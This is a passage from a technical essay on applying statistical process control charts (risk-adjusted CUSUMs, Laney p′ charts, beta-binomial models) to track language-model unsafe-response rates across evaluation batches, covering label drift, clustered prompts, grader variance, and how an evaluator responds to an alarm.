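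This pooling biases the estimates for types that really are unusual. An attack that succeeded on 5 of its first 10 prompts would get an estimate of 30%. If its true rate were 50%, the next 10 prompts would produce about 5 unsafe responses instead of the predicted 3, and an unchanged model would appear to be getting worse. Pooling direct and adversarial prompts would create a larger bias, since their rates differ tenfold. Three or four types also provide little data for estimating how much types vary, so the evaluator has to choose K largely by judgment.

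### Labels that change or mislead

Risk adjustment depends on the labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours*, a paper on hospital mortality, gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients. One is diagnosed with stroke and the other with fainting, so an adjustment based on diagnosis gives them different expected outcomes and adds bias. Two evaluators could similarly disagree about whether a role-play request is direct or adversarial.

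A drift in labelling can trigger an alarm by itself. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose ratio of observed to expected deaths rose from 99 to 118 in a year, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. Observed deaths had been stable, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals, where staff had begun to record fewer of each patient's other illnesses. This change in recording probably made the patients look healthier than they were.

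Mislabelled prompts can also hide a decline. Suppose the mix in the invented series had stayed at 32 and 8, so that the higher counts were a real deterioration, but from batch 7 someone labelled 8 of the direct requests as adversarial. The risk-adjusted CUSUM would reach only 0.99 by batch 10 instead of 6.19. Steiner and colleagues similarly note that surgeons can overstate a patient's risk, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. An evaluator should label the prompts before running them, and the person who labels them shouldn't see the responses.

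Publishing results creates an incentive to relabel. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that the Mid-Staffordshire hospital trust had an adjusted death ratio of 19.87 for broken hips, against a national average of 100. The trust attributed this to "substantially improved coding procedures" at about the same time as the hospital regulator was calling it appalling. Brian Jarman, who developed the ratios, replied that analysts can detect sudden changes in coding, and that such changes barely affect the relative position of most hospitals.

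### Difficulty that depends on the model

Even perfect labels may not always mean the same thing. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, describe the *constant risk fallacy*, the assumption that a risk factor has the same effect everywhere. When the effect varies, adjustment can increase the bias it is supposed to remove. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, found that the effects of risk factors differed greatly among four English hospitals. For two of the factors, other illnesses and emergency admission, this seemed to be partly because the hospitals recorded or admitted patients differently.

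For language models this may be the most serious difficulty, because further training can make one kind of attack much harder and leave another as easy as before. Suppose a new version of the model in the invented series failed on 4% of direct requests and 16% of adversarial ones. It would look worse with the original mix, averaging 2.56 unsafe responses against an expected 2.24 at the old rates, but better with the new mix, averaging 4.48 against an expected 5.12. Separate charts for each type of request could describe this change, which no single adjusted figure could.

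The expected rates also become outdated when an AI model becomes safer. Woodall and colleagues advise updating risk models periodically because old ones begin to overestimate the risk. Expected rates that are too high can hide a later decline in safety, just as a prior from a less safe version can. Estimating the rates again for a new model version is safer, even though it means starting with little data.

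### Adjusting away a real decline

A reasonable rule is to adjust for what the evaluator chose, such as the mix of prompts, but not for what the developer changed. If a developer introduces a faulty system prompt and the evaluator treats it as one more condition, the regression will include the resulting unsafe responses in the expected rate. The same thing happens to a decline in safety if the evaluator labels prompts as difficult because the model failed on them.

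Adjustment also can't account for differences that weren't measured. Lilford and Pronovost use the term *case-mix adjustment fallacy* for the error of attributing whatever difference remains after adjustment to the quality of care. In AI evaluations, new adversarial prompts may be better written than old ones with the same label. After an alarm, an evaluator can check for this by rerunning some of the old prompts on the current model. If the developer still has the previous model, running the new prompts on it is even better, because this compares both models on identical prompts.

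Mohammed and Stevens recommend plotting observed and expected deaths separately, which takes little extra work. In the invented series, the two lines would rise together after batch 6, so an evaluator would see that the prompts had changed and could then decide whether the new mix was intended. If the new mix reflects a real increase in adversarial use, people are receiving more unsafe responses even though the model hasn't changed, and the developer may need to act.

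## Variation between batches that sampling does not explain

Most of the charts for counts assume that, after accounting for prompt types, in-control batches differ only because each is a limited sample. In practice, they often differ by more. *Overdispersion* is variation between batches beyond what independent sampling at one rate would produce.

A second invented series of six 40-prompt batches has 0, 4, 0, 5, 0 and 4 unsafe responses. The total is 13, the same as in the first six batches of the main invented series, so a p chart gives both the same limits. A simple check is to standardise each count, square the scores and add them. If sampling alone causes the variation, the sum should be about 5, one less than the number of batches, and should exceed 11.1 about 5% of the time. It is 14.1 for the second invented series and 0.4 for the main one.

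A lasting shift would also raise this sum, so an evaluator has to look at the order of the batches. After a shift, the counts stay near a new level, whereas overdispersed counts keep moving above and below the old one. Risk adjustment accounts for known differences in prompts by changing the expected count. Overdispersion is the variation that remains after that adjustment, so it depends partly on what the evaluator has recorded. If two graders had alternated batches in the second invented series, and the one who graded the even-numbered batches was stricter, a record of who graded each batch would explain nearly all the extra variation.

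### Clustered prompts and effective sample size

Responses to the same prompt, or to prompts written from one template, tend to be safe or unsafe together. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark authors generate many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A batch of such prompts contains less information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

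The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the responses in a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so it is 0 if the groups don't differ and 1 if every response in a group gets the same mark. If a single response has variance v, the sum of m independent responses has variance mv. In a group, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a further ρv. Dividing the total by mv gives the *design effect*:

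1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. If 40 responses come from 8 prompts sampled 5 times each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the batch is equivalent to about 13 independent responses.

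The standard deviation of the unsafe count then rises by a factor of √3, from 1.45 to 2.52 at a rate of 5.6%. The p chart's upper limit rises from 16.5% to 24.5%, so an alarm takes 10 unsafe responses instead of 7. If each prompt's own chance of failure follows a beta distribution, an evaluator who ignored the clustering and kept the alarm level at 7 would get a false alarm about every 15 batches instead of every 159. Even the corrected level of 10 gives a false alarm every 69 batches, because clustered counts have a longer upper tail. Clustering also means that 35% of batches would have no unsafe responses, compared with 10% if the responses were independent. Kaur therefore treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and warns against putting it into exact binomial formulas.

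Q scores have the same problem. After 13 unsafe responses in 240, a mid-p Q chart signals if the next batch has 9 or more. That would happen in about 2.6% of these clustered batches, compared with 0.03% of independent ones. Clustering would also cut the in-control average run length (ARL) of a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3 from 118 batches to about 16.

A rough correction is to divide each mid-p score by the square root of the design effect. If the main invented series had used 8 prompts sampled 5 times each, the score for batch 7 would fall from 1.54 to 0.89, and the CUSUM would reach only 1.08 by batch 10 instead of 3.33. The correction prevents false alarms but can't recover the lost information. A doubling of the unsafe rate becomes a shift of 0.9 standard deviations instead of 1.5, so the ceiling on the detectable difference reaches 3 only after 12 earlier batches instead of 4.

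These figures apply when each batch has new prompts. If the evaluator uses the same 8 prompts every week, differences between prompts don't make the batches vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the noise from resampling answers "prediction noise" and the noise from the choice of questions "data noise". A fixed set of prompts, such as anchors, has only prediction noise from week to week. With ρ = 0.5, the variance between batches would be half the binomial figure, so repeated sampling suits anchor prompts. With new prompts, using 40 different prompts once each is better.

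### Measured variation across samples and wordings

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides evidence on whether a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a grader labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. With only two labels, the average across models fell from 25% to between 11% and 18%, depending on how partial compliance was counted. Most prompts got the same label all 20 times, which implies strong correlation within prompts.

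Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible for testing whether a particular prompt is dangerous, but for tracking an overall rate with a fixed number of responses, it has the drawback described above.

Different wordings of a request also tend to get the same result, though less reliably. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests. Each request had an original wording and four variants: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. The average unsafe rate across models was between 8% and 13% for every wording. But 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe response in at least one variant.

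These results allow a rough estimate of ρ. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unsafe rate averaged 10.2% across the five wordings, and 27.8% of requests were unsafe in at least one. If the wordings were independent, about 41% would be. A beta-binomial model fits both figures with a ρ of about 0.3, and the same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives about 0.6. Five wordings of a request therefore give about as much information as 2.3 independent prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates ignore differences in average rate between wordings, but 0.5 seems a reasonable working figure.

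Template clustering can be much stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, which gives a design effect of about 40. Accounting for this clustering widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A safety evaluator who fills one attack template with dozens of harmful topics could face a similar problem.

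The two safety studies got different results at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. Larsen found that labels still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wordings five times on two models, and no safe request became unsafe. Some of the difference probably comes from the models and from Larsen's third label. Larsen's main grader also ran with its default randomness, whereas Zhou's ran at temperature 0. Larsen's grader gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama 3.1. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee stable results, and an evaluator should check stability on the model and grader in use.

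### Measured variation from graders and settings

The wording of a grader's instructions can change the measured harmful rate even when the responses stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for an automated grader, all with the same definition of harm. One grader model used each version to grade the same set of responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests were by far the category most sensitive to the wording.

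Across the 12 versions of the grader's wording, the standard deviation of DeepSeek V3's rate is 8.8 points. Sampling error in a batch of 40 at that rate is about 7 points, so a team that reworded its grader before every batch could more than double the variance of the rates on its chart. If the team reworded the grader only once, the change would look like a shift in the model.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divided the variance of an average safety score among its sources. Three graders, using five versions of the instructions, marked 141 responses that four models gave to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less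 than 0.5% on average.

That seems to contradict Zhang, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected different graders differently, and averaging over graders hides such effects. Also, 94% of Messing's responses were safe, so there were few borderline cases that a change of wording could affect. In the safety data and a second application, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

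Someone charting a single model over time can avoid much of this variance. A grader that is always too strict raises every batch's rate equally, so it doesn't add variation between batches. The evaluator should keep the grader's model version, instructions and temperature constant, and regrade some old responses whenever any of them has to change. Using several graders, as Messing recommends, helps estimate the true level of safety, but the panel also has to stay the same.

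Asking one grader the same question repeatedly does little to reduce grading error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models each judge ten times whether answers matched a reference. On the main part of the benchmark, repeated ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These models weren't grading safety, but a grader that consistently misreads a safety rule would also repeat its error.

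Changing how a model is run can shift its measured safety rate as much as changing the grader. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks in 60,112 scored evaluations. In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the two formats also used different scoring methods. One scaffold (software that splits a task among several model calls) lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On the same questions about flattering users, it lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

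An evaluator who knows of a change between batches should start a new chart or adjust for it. Some changes are harder to see. For AI agents, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retry rules, tool errors and external environments among the sources of run-to-run variation. If these differ from week to week and nobody records them, their effects appear as overdispersion.

### Laney's p′ chart

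Manufacturers encountered overdispersion long before AI evaluators did, mostly with very large samples. Sampling error shrinks as a sample grows, but differences between batches don't, so the p chart's limits become far too narrow. The usual remedy was to treat each batch's rate as an ordinary measurement and set the chart's limits from the observed variation. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, objects that this gives large and small batches the same limits.

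Laney's p′ chart (pronounced "p-prime") keeps limits that depend on batch size but measures the spread instead of assuming it:

1. Standardise each batch's rate, zᵢ = (rᵢ − p̄)/sᵢ, where p̄ is the overall rate and sᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).
2. Take the absolute difference between each score and the one before it, called the moving range.
3. Average the moving ranges and divide by 1.128, the average difference between two independent standard normal values. The result is σz.
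4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3sᵢσz.

If sampling explains all the variation, σz should be about 1 and the chart is an ordinary p chart. A lasting shift has little effect on σz because σz is estimated from moving ranges, and the shift affects only one of those ranges. Over all ten batches of the main invented series, σz is 0.39, while the ordinary standard deviation of the scores is 0.93 because it includes the rise after batch 6.

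With only six batches, the estimate can go badly wrong in either direction:

| | Main invented series, batches 1 to 6 | Second invented series |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 5, 0, 4 |
| Alarm level on the p chart | 7 | 7 |
| σz | 0.25 | 2.72 |
| Alarm level on the p′ chart | 4 | 14 |

If thirteen unsafe responses were scattered at random over six batches, they would be spread as evenly as in the main series only 1.7% of the time. The p′ chart's limits are calculated as if this chance evenness were a property of the process. An unchanged model with a rate of 5.6% has 4 or more unsafe responses in 18% of batches, so the chart would give a false alarm about every five or six batches. In the second invented series, the p′ chart would not signal until a third of the responses were unsafe.

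An evaluator can make the chart self-starting by calculating p̄ and σz from the earlier batches only and dividing the new batch's score by σz. Batch 7 of the main series would then be 8 estimated standard deviations above the average, which is absurd for 5 unsafe responses out of 40. Using Student's t distribution would make this score less extreme, as it does on the normal Q chart. A simpler safeguard is to keep σz at 1 or above unless the batches reuse the same prompts.

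### A between-batch variance

A single multiplier also fails when batch sizes differ. Suppose the underlying rate varies from batch to batch around a mean of p, with a standard deviation of τ. The observed rate then has variance

p(1 − p)/n + τ²(1 − 1/n)

Sampling variation shrinks as n grows, but the remaining variation between batches hardly changes. With p = 5.6% and τ = 3 percentage points, the correct multiplier is 1.29 for a batch of 40 and 1.93 for a batch of 160. A σz estimated mostly from small batches would therefore make the limits for large batches too narrow, and one estimated mostly from large batches would make the limits for small batches too wide. Goedhart and Woodall (2021), in *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation*, propose limits for batches whose underlying rate and sample size both vary.

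For small counts, the natural model is the beta-binomial, with each batch's rate drawn from a beta distribution. Its design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, as for clustered prompts, but here the whole batch is one group and ρ = τ²/(p(1 − p)). In the example, ρ is only 0.017, but it raises the false-alarm rate of a p chart with an alarm level of 7 from one in 159 batches to one in 33. An alarm level of 9 would bring the rate back to one in 155. A batch is never worth more than 1/ρ, or about 59, independent responses, however many prompts it contains. Splitting the prompts over more days would help more than enlarging the batch.

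The Bayesian charts also used a beta-binomial distribution, but there it represented uncertainty about a single fixed rate. That uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, while variation between batches remains even when the evaluator knows the average rate exactly. A self-starting version therefore has to learn both p and ρ. It starts with a prior for the two, weights each combination of values by how well it predicts the earlier batches, and uses those weights to average the predicted probabilities of the new count. The resulting mid-p scores can go on a CUSUM as before.

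This is more work than the p′ chart, but the prior keeps the estimated spread from falling toward zero when six batches happen to have similar rates. Some evidence for the approach comes from a related problem, building confidence intervals for clustered questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods for this and found that only the Bayesian method with a clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

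### Whether to estimate the spread

Measuring the spread between batches matters because false alarms make a chart useless. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) describes a circuit-board factory that inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. On a p chart, 23 of the first 25 days fell outside the limits, and a thorough investigation found no assignable causes. In a chip-packaging example, 20 baseline lots fell within the limits of a p′ chart. A later bad lot fell outside them, and engineers traced it to a variation in incoming material.

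A p′ chart can count real instability as normal variation. SPC for Excel (2019) applies one to the share of a health organisation's members who telephoned each month. The share rose from about 43% in the first four months to about 56% in the last four. Each of those last months covered at least 14,000 members, so sampling error was about 0.4 percentage points. Yet the chart flags only July 2007, when the share briefly fell to 34%.

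That one month accounts for nearly half the total of the moving ranges. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes software that screens out extreme ranges by default. Without the two ranges that involve July, σz falls from 9.2 to 5.6, and all four months of 2008 are above the upper limit. Screening is worthwhile, but it wouldn't help with the second invented series, where every range is large. The evaluator would instead have to find out that two graders were taking turns.

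The choice is harder when there are few past batches. With normally distributed scores, σz estimated from ten batches has a standard error of about 30%. If the estimate is 30% too low, the upper limit falls at 2.1 true standard deviations and 1.8% of in-control batches give false alarms, whereas an estimate 30% too high puts the limit at 3.9 and reduces false alarms to 0.005%. For samples of 300 with a constant 5% failure rate, the study of p′ charts recommends 5,000 baseline samples, compared with 1,000 for the p chart. The p′ limits in that study also tended to be too wide when the true rate varied.

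Testing for overdispersion before allowing for it doesn't solve the problem, because if τ were 3 points, the sum-of-squares check on ten batches of 40 would detect it only about a third of the time. Methods that estimate clustering from the groups within a sample also need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual clustered standard errors are too small with few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to measure the correlation within groups precisely.

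With ten batches or fewer, it seems best to remove as much of the variation as possible by using one response per distinct request and keeping the grader and settings fixed. The evaluator can then run the same batch several times over a few days to measure how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. This misses variation from new prompts, but it gives a starting value for the spread sooner than months of weekly batches would.

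It also helps to calculate the chart twice, once with no extra variation and once with a plausible amount. In the main invented series, a between-batch standard deviation of 3 points would reduce the mid-p CUSUM at batch 10 from 3.33 to about 2.1, below the limit of 3. When a plausible amount of variation removes an alarm like this, it makes sense to run more prompts before attributing the alarm to the model.

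## Using these charts on language model evaluations

No published study appears to have tested a Q chart or a self-starting CUSUM on batches of safety evaluations. The case for doing so rests on their use in factories and hospitals, on calculations like those for the invented series, and on some related work with language models. Xie proposes treating the whole deployment of language models as statistical process control, but that is a position paper. The mathematics should apply wherever its assumptions hold, but it is unknown how often real evaluation batches satisfy them.

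The closest evidence on safety batches, from *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), shows that small ones can mislead. Xu and colleagues studied models that train on their own outputs, and tested whether this training made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 percentage points, but with 50 prompts the fall disappeared. Three repetitions of the measurement then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The −11.5 was statistically significant, but the other two changes were much smaller, so Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

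### Detecting that a served model has changed

People who use a model through an API (a connection that lets their software send it prompts) usually can't see when the provider alters it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" each time and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the monitor compared averages over the latest 24 responses with averages over the 24 before them. It raised an alarm when the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean of these differences.

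This is close to a self-starting Shewhart chart with an extremely wide limit. The limit is probably so wide partly because successive differences share most of their data. The running mean and standard deviation used 100 differences, but those came from only 147 hourly responses, enough for about three comparisons that don't overlap. A standard deviation estimated from differences that overlap this much can easily be much too small.

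The monitor flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody knows how many were real. Of the providers Chauvin and colleagues name as contacted, two did not reply and two would not share details. The researchers mention CUSUM charts as a possible improvement they had not tried.

Firmer evidence came from 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models. With the one-letter prompt, 91.5% of the time a randomly chosen comparison between the original and an altered copy gave a larger difference than one between two samples of the original. With a test of 100 algebra questions, the figure was 87.8%. At the study's prices, running the algebra test hourly for a year would cost $332, and running the one-letter prompt would cost $0.14.

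In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through a large API gateway returned log probabilities. Their method works without log probabilities. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model visibly changes which token it returns. They tried this on 131 endpoints.

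Neither method shows whether a change affected safety. New hardware can trigger an alarm, and one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial alteration to how the model splits text into tokens. Both methods would still be useful alongside a safety chart, because an evaluator could run extra safety prompts as soon as the fingerprint changes instead of waiting for the weekly batch. Knowing the date of a change would also let the evaluator make one planned comparison instead of searching over every possible change point.

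### Declines that begin before the baseline

Self-starting charts need a stable initial period, which long conversations may not have. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models on 30 conversations each. In each 100-turn conversation, the model had to keep track of something such as a budget or warehouse stock, and every turn had one exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions never became harder. The decline started immediately, so there was no stable period from which to estimate a chart's baseline.

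In a separate arm, Şenol replaced the growing transcript with a correct summary of the task so far. This removed the early collapse, leaving only the scheduled changes in difficulty. A CUSUM of accuracy detected these within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations for one model and 1 of 18 for another.

Those detection rates are weaker evidence about CUSUMs in general than they seem. The chart plotted a 20-turn average and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not signal before turn 40, but some of the changes came at turn 34. A later version without that restriction caught 14 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B, where the original had caught 6, but it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no scheduled change.

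Small samples also made detection difficult. In Şenol's simulations, with only one conversation, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for an 80% chance of detection. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. A chart that follows one conversation from start to finish has too little data and may have no valid baseline. Evaluators of long conversations would do better to treat early and late turns as different prompt types and chart each type across batches, with many conversations per batch.

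The study also gives a reason to chart the outcome itself, since a related measure can look reassuring while the outcome gets worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the conversation, while a score for the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Two capability cases

The best-documented failures of routine monitoring concern the quality of a model's answers. They are capability cases, and safety enters only by analogy.

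Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of those requests from August 5. A routine change on August 29 began to increase that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Users complained, but the company's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

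A safety chart might have done no better. Suppose a model's normal unsafe rate is 5.6%, and the rate doubles for requests sent to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate becomes 5.64%, and with 16% it becomes 6.5%. No chart of 40-prompt batches would detect either increase in a useful time. Even if every misrouted request produced an unsafe response, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate only to 6.4%. Misrouting 16% would raise it to 20.7%, which a chart should catch quickly.

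Infrequent batches can also miss short-lived faults. Another of the bugs corrupted some outputs of Claude Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28. A weekly batch run on a random day would have had only about an even chance of falling in that period. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

A different problem appeared in spring 2026, when users of the coding tool Claude Code reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes in its products. The API was unaffected, so an outside evaluator who tested only through the API would have found nothing. One change, a system prompt instruction to keep responses short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3%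 drop, and it withdrew the instruction four days after release. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public build.

MarginLab, an independent group, tracks Claude Code by running 50 software-engineering tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker also combines results by week and month, and flags statistically significant drops. If the normal success rate were known to be about 50%, a two-sided test at the 5% level would need a change of about 14 percentage points in one day's 50 tasks, 5 in a week's 350, or 2.6 in four weeks' 1,400. A 3-point drop would therefore show up only in about a month of results.

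An unchanged system would cross that daily threshold on about 18 days a year. Half of those crossings would look like declines, giving one false report of a decline about every 40 days. After a real drop of 7 points (one standard deviation), the daily test would take about 6 days on average to signal. A one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would take a little over 8 days, but it would raise a false alarm only once every 335 days on average, about an eighth as often as the daily test.

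Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the most capable model. This matches what users experience, but it means a drop in performance could come from either the tool or the model.

### Setting up a chart

The evaluator should first define what counts as an unsafe response and how to handle responses that are missing or cut off. In a study by Xu and colleagues, one trained model became wordier, and the share of its answers cut off by a fixed length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one. In a safety batch, a cut-off response could pass as safe because the harmful part never appeared. It makes sense to record the number of missing and cut-off responses in every batch and investigate any jump.

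The grader has to be good at the task as well as fixed. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied alarms on individual outputs, which is a different problem from tracking a rate. Their monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs with a grader trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose grader on conversations from human red-teamers. A simple threshold on the grader's score was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests, so improving the grader may help more than refining the alarm rule.

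If a grader missed a random fifth of unsafe responses, a chart would lose little sensitivity. Doubling the true rate would shift the expected result for a batch of 40 by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for a perfect grader. A grader that consistently misses one kind of failure is more dangerous, because that kind could become common without changing the charted rate.

Each batch also needs a record of its conditions:

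- the type of every prompt, labelled before the run
- the model and product version, the system prompt and the sampling settings
- the grader's version and instructions
- the time of the run and any tool errors or retries

Before relying on the chart, the evaluator should run the unchanged model several times to see how much its results vary. Xu and colleagues did this for a measure of newly solved problems, which should have been zero for an untrained model. One comparison gave exactly zero, but the average over all comparisons among eleven evaluations was 5.8%. With only four evaluations, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get within 2 points of the eleven-evaluation average. Safety rates are a different measure, so these numbers are only a guide, but two or three repeat runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

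The e-detector suits evaluators who can justify a cap, and the mid-p CUSUM suits most others. If the prompt mix changes, the CUSUM should use only the anchor prompts until there is enough data for a risk-adjusted chart.

The limit, h, should depend on how many false alarms the team can tolerate over the planned monitoring period. Over 26 weekly batches, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm with h = 3 and 7% with h = 4. If an alarm means an afternoon of rerunning prompts, 20% seems acceptable. If it delays a product launch, 7% may be better. The team has to choose the limit before seeing the results, because the mid-p CUSUM of the invented series signals with h = 3 but not with h = 4.

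An ordinary significance test repeated every week is a poor substitute for a control chart. With 26 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on pipelines in which one language model grades another, found that a fixed-level test repeated at every step raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

### Several metrics at once

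An evaluator may want separate charts for, say, eight categories of harm. If the charts are independent CUSUMs, each with h = 3 and an in-control ARL of 118 batches, the first false alarm will come after about 15 batches on average.

Raising h to 5 increases each chart's ARL to 931 and brings the joint ARL back to about 116. When the in-control rates are known, detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about four more batches. A self-starting chart with little history can miss the shift entirely. For example, the mid-p CUSUM of the invented series would never have reached 5.

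Betting-based charts offer an alternative, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The evaluator can average the eight totals and compare the result with a single threshold, and the guarantee holds even if the metrics are correlated. But averaging delays detection when only one metric rises. If the invented series were one of eight metrics and the other seven totals were near zero, its e-detector would need a total of about 944 instead of 118. It would signal at batch 11 instead of batch 9, provided batch 11 also had 5 unsafe responses.

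Another approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged results that are false. For eight p-values and a target of 5%, the usual procedure compares the smallest with 5%/8, the next with 2 × 5%/8, and so on up to 5%. It then flags the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones. When Xu and colleagues applied this method to 60 mathematics problems at once, it flagged nothing in any of eleven tests on an unchanged model. The method suits a single planned comparison, such as the one between an old model and its replacement. It would still give a false alarm about every 20 weeks if repeated weekly at 5% on a model that never changed.

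One unsafe response can count towards several overlapping categories, so their charts often signal together. Four alarms in the same week may all come from the same few responses. A practical arrangement is to name one main chart in advance, give the most dangerous categories their own charts with wider limits, and use everything else only to help investigate alarms.

### When a new model restarts the chart

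After a restart, a self-starting chart uses the new model's rate as its baseline, however high that rate is. If four releases in a row each raised the unsafe rate by a fifth, the rate would go from 5.6% to 11.6%, and a chart restarted at each release could not detect the increase. But if the new model is much safer than the old one, carrying the old record across the release can hide a later decline in safety, as can a prior based on a less safe version.

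When a new version is released, it seems best to compare it directly with the old one before restarting the chart. The evaluator runs the same prompts on both versions and uses the same grader. At a starting rate of 5.6%, about 300 independent responses from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a one-fifth increase in the rate would take about 5,700 responses from each. The new version's 300 responses, equal to seven or eight ordinary batches, can then be the first data on its chart.

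To catch a slow climb over several releases, the evaluator should also compare each new version with the first accepted one, or keep one chart that has a fixed cap and never restarts.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. A chart should test the effect of a new system prompt or a server software update, so the evaluator should mark the date of the change and continue the chart without restarting it. The Claude Code instruction to write shorter answers, for example, would have looked too minor to justify a restart. The evaluator should treat an unannounced change at an outside provider the same way, even if a fingerprint has revealed its date.

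If a developer releases a model every month, weekly batches give each version only four points. That is barely enough history to detect a doubling of the rate, and the next version replaces the model before more data arrive. A self-starting chart is then of little use, and the comparison at each release matters much more.

### After an alarm

Several cheap checks should come before anyone blames the model, in roughly this order:

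1. Check the record of the recent batches for changes in prompt mix, settings, grader version, or missing and cut-off responses.
2. Regrade a set of old responses with the current grader.
3. Rerun the anchor prompts on the current model.
4. If the earlier model is still available, run the new prompts on it.
5. Read the unsafe responses.

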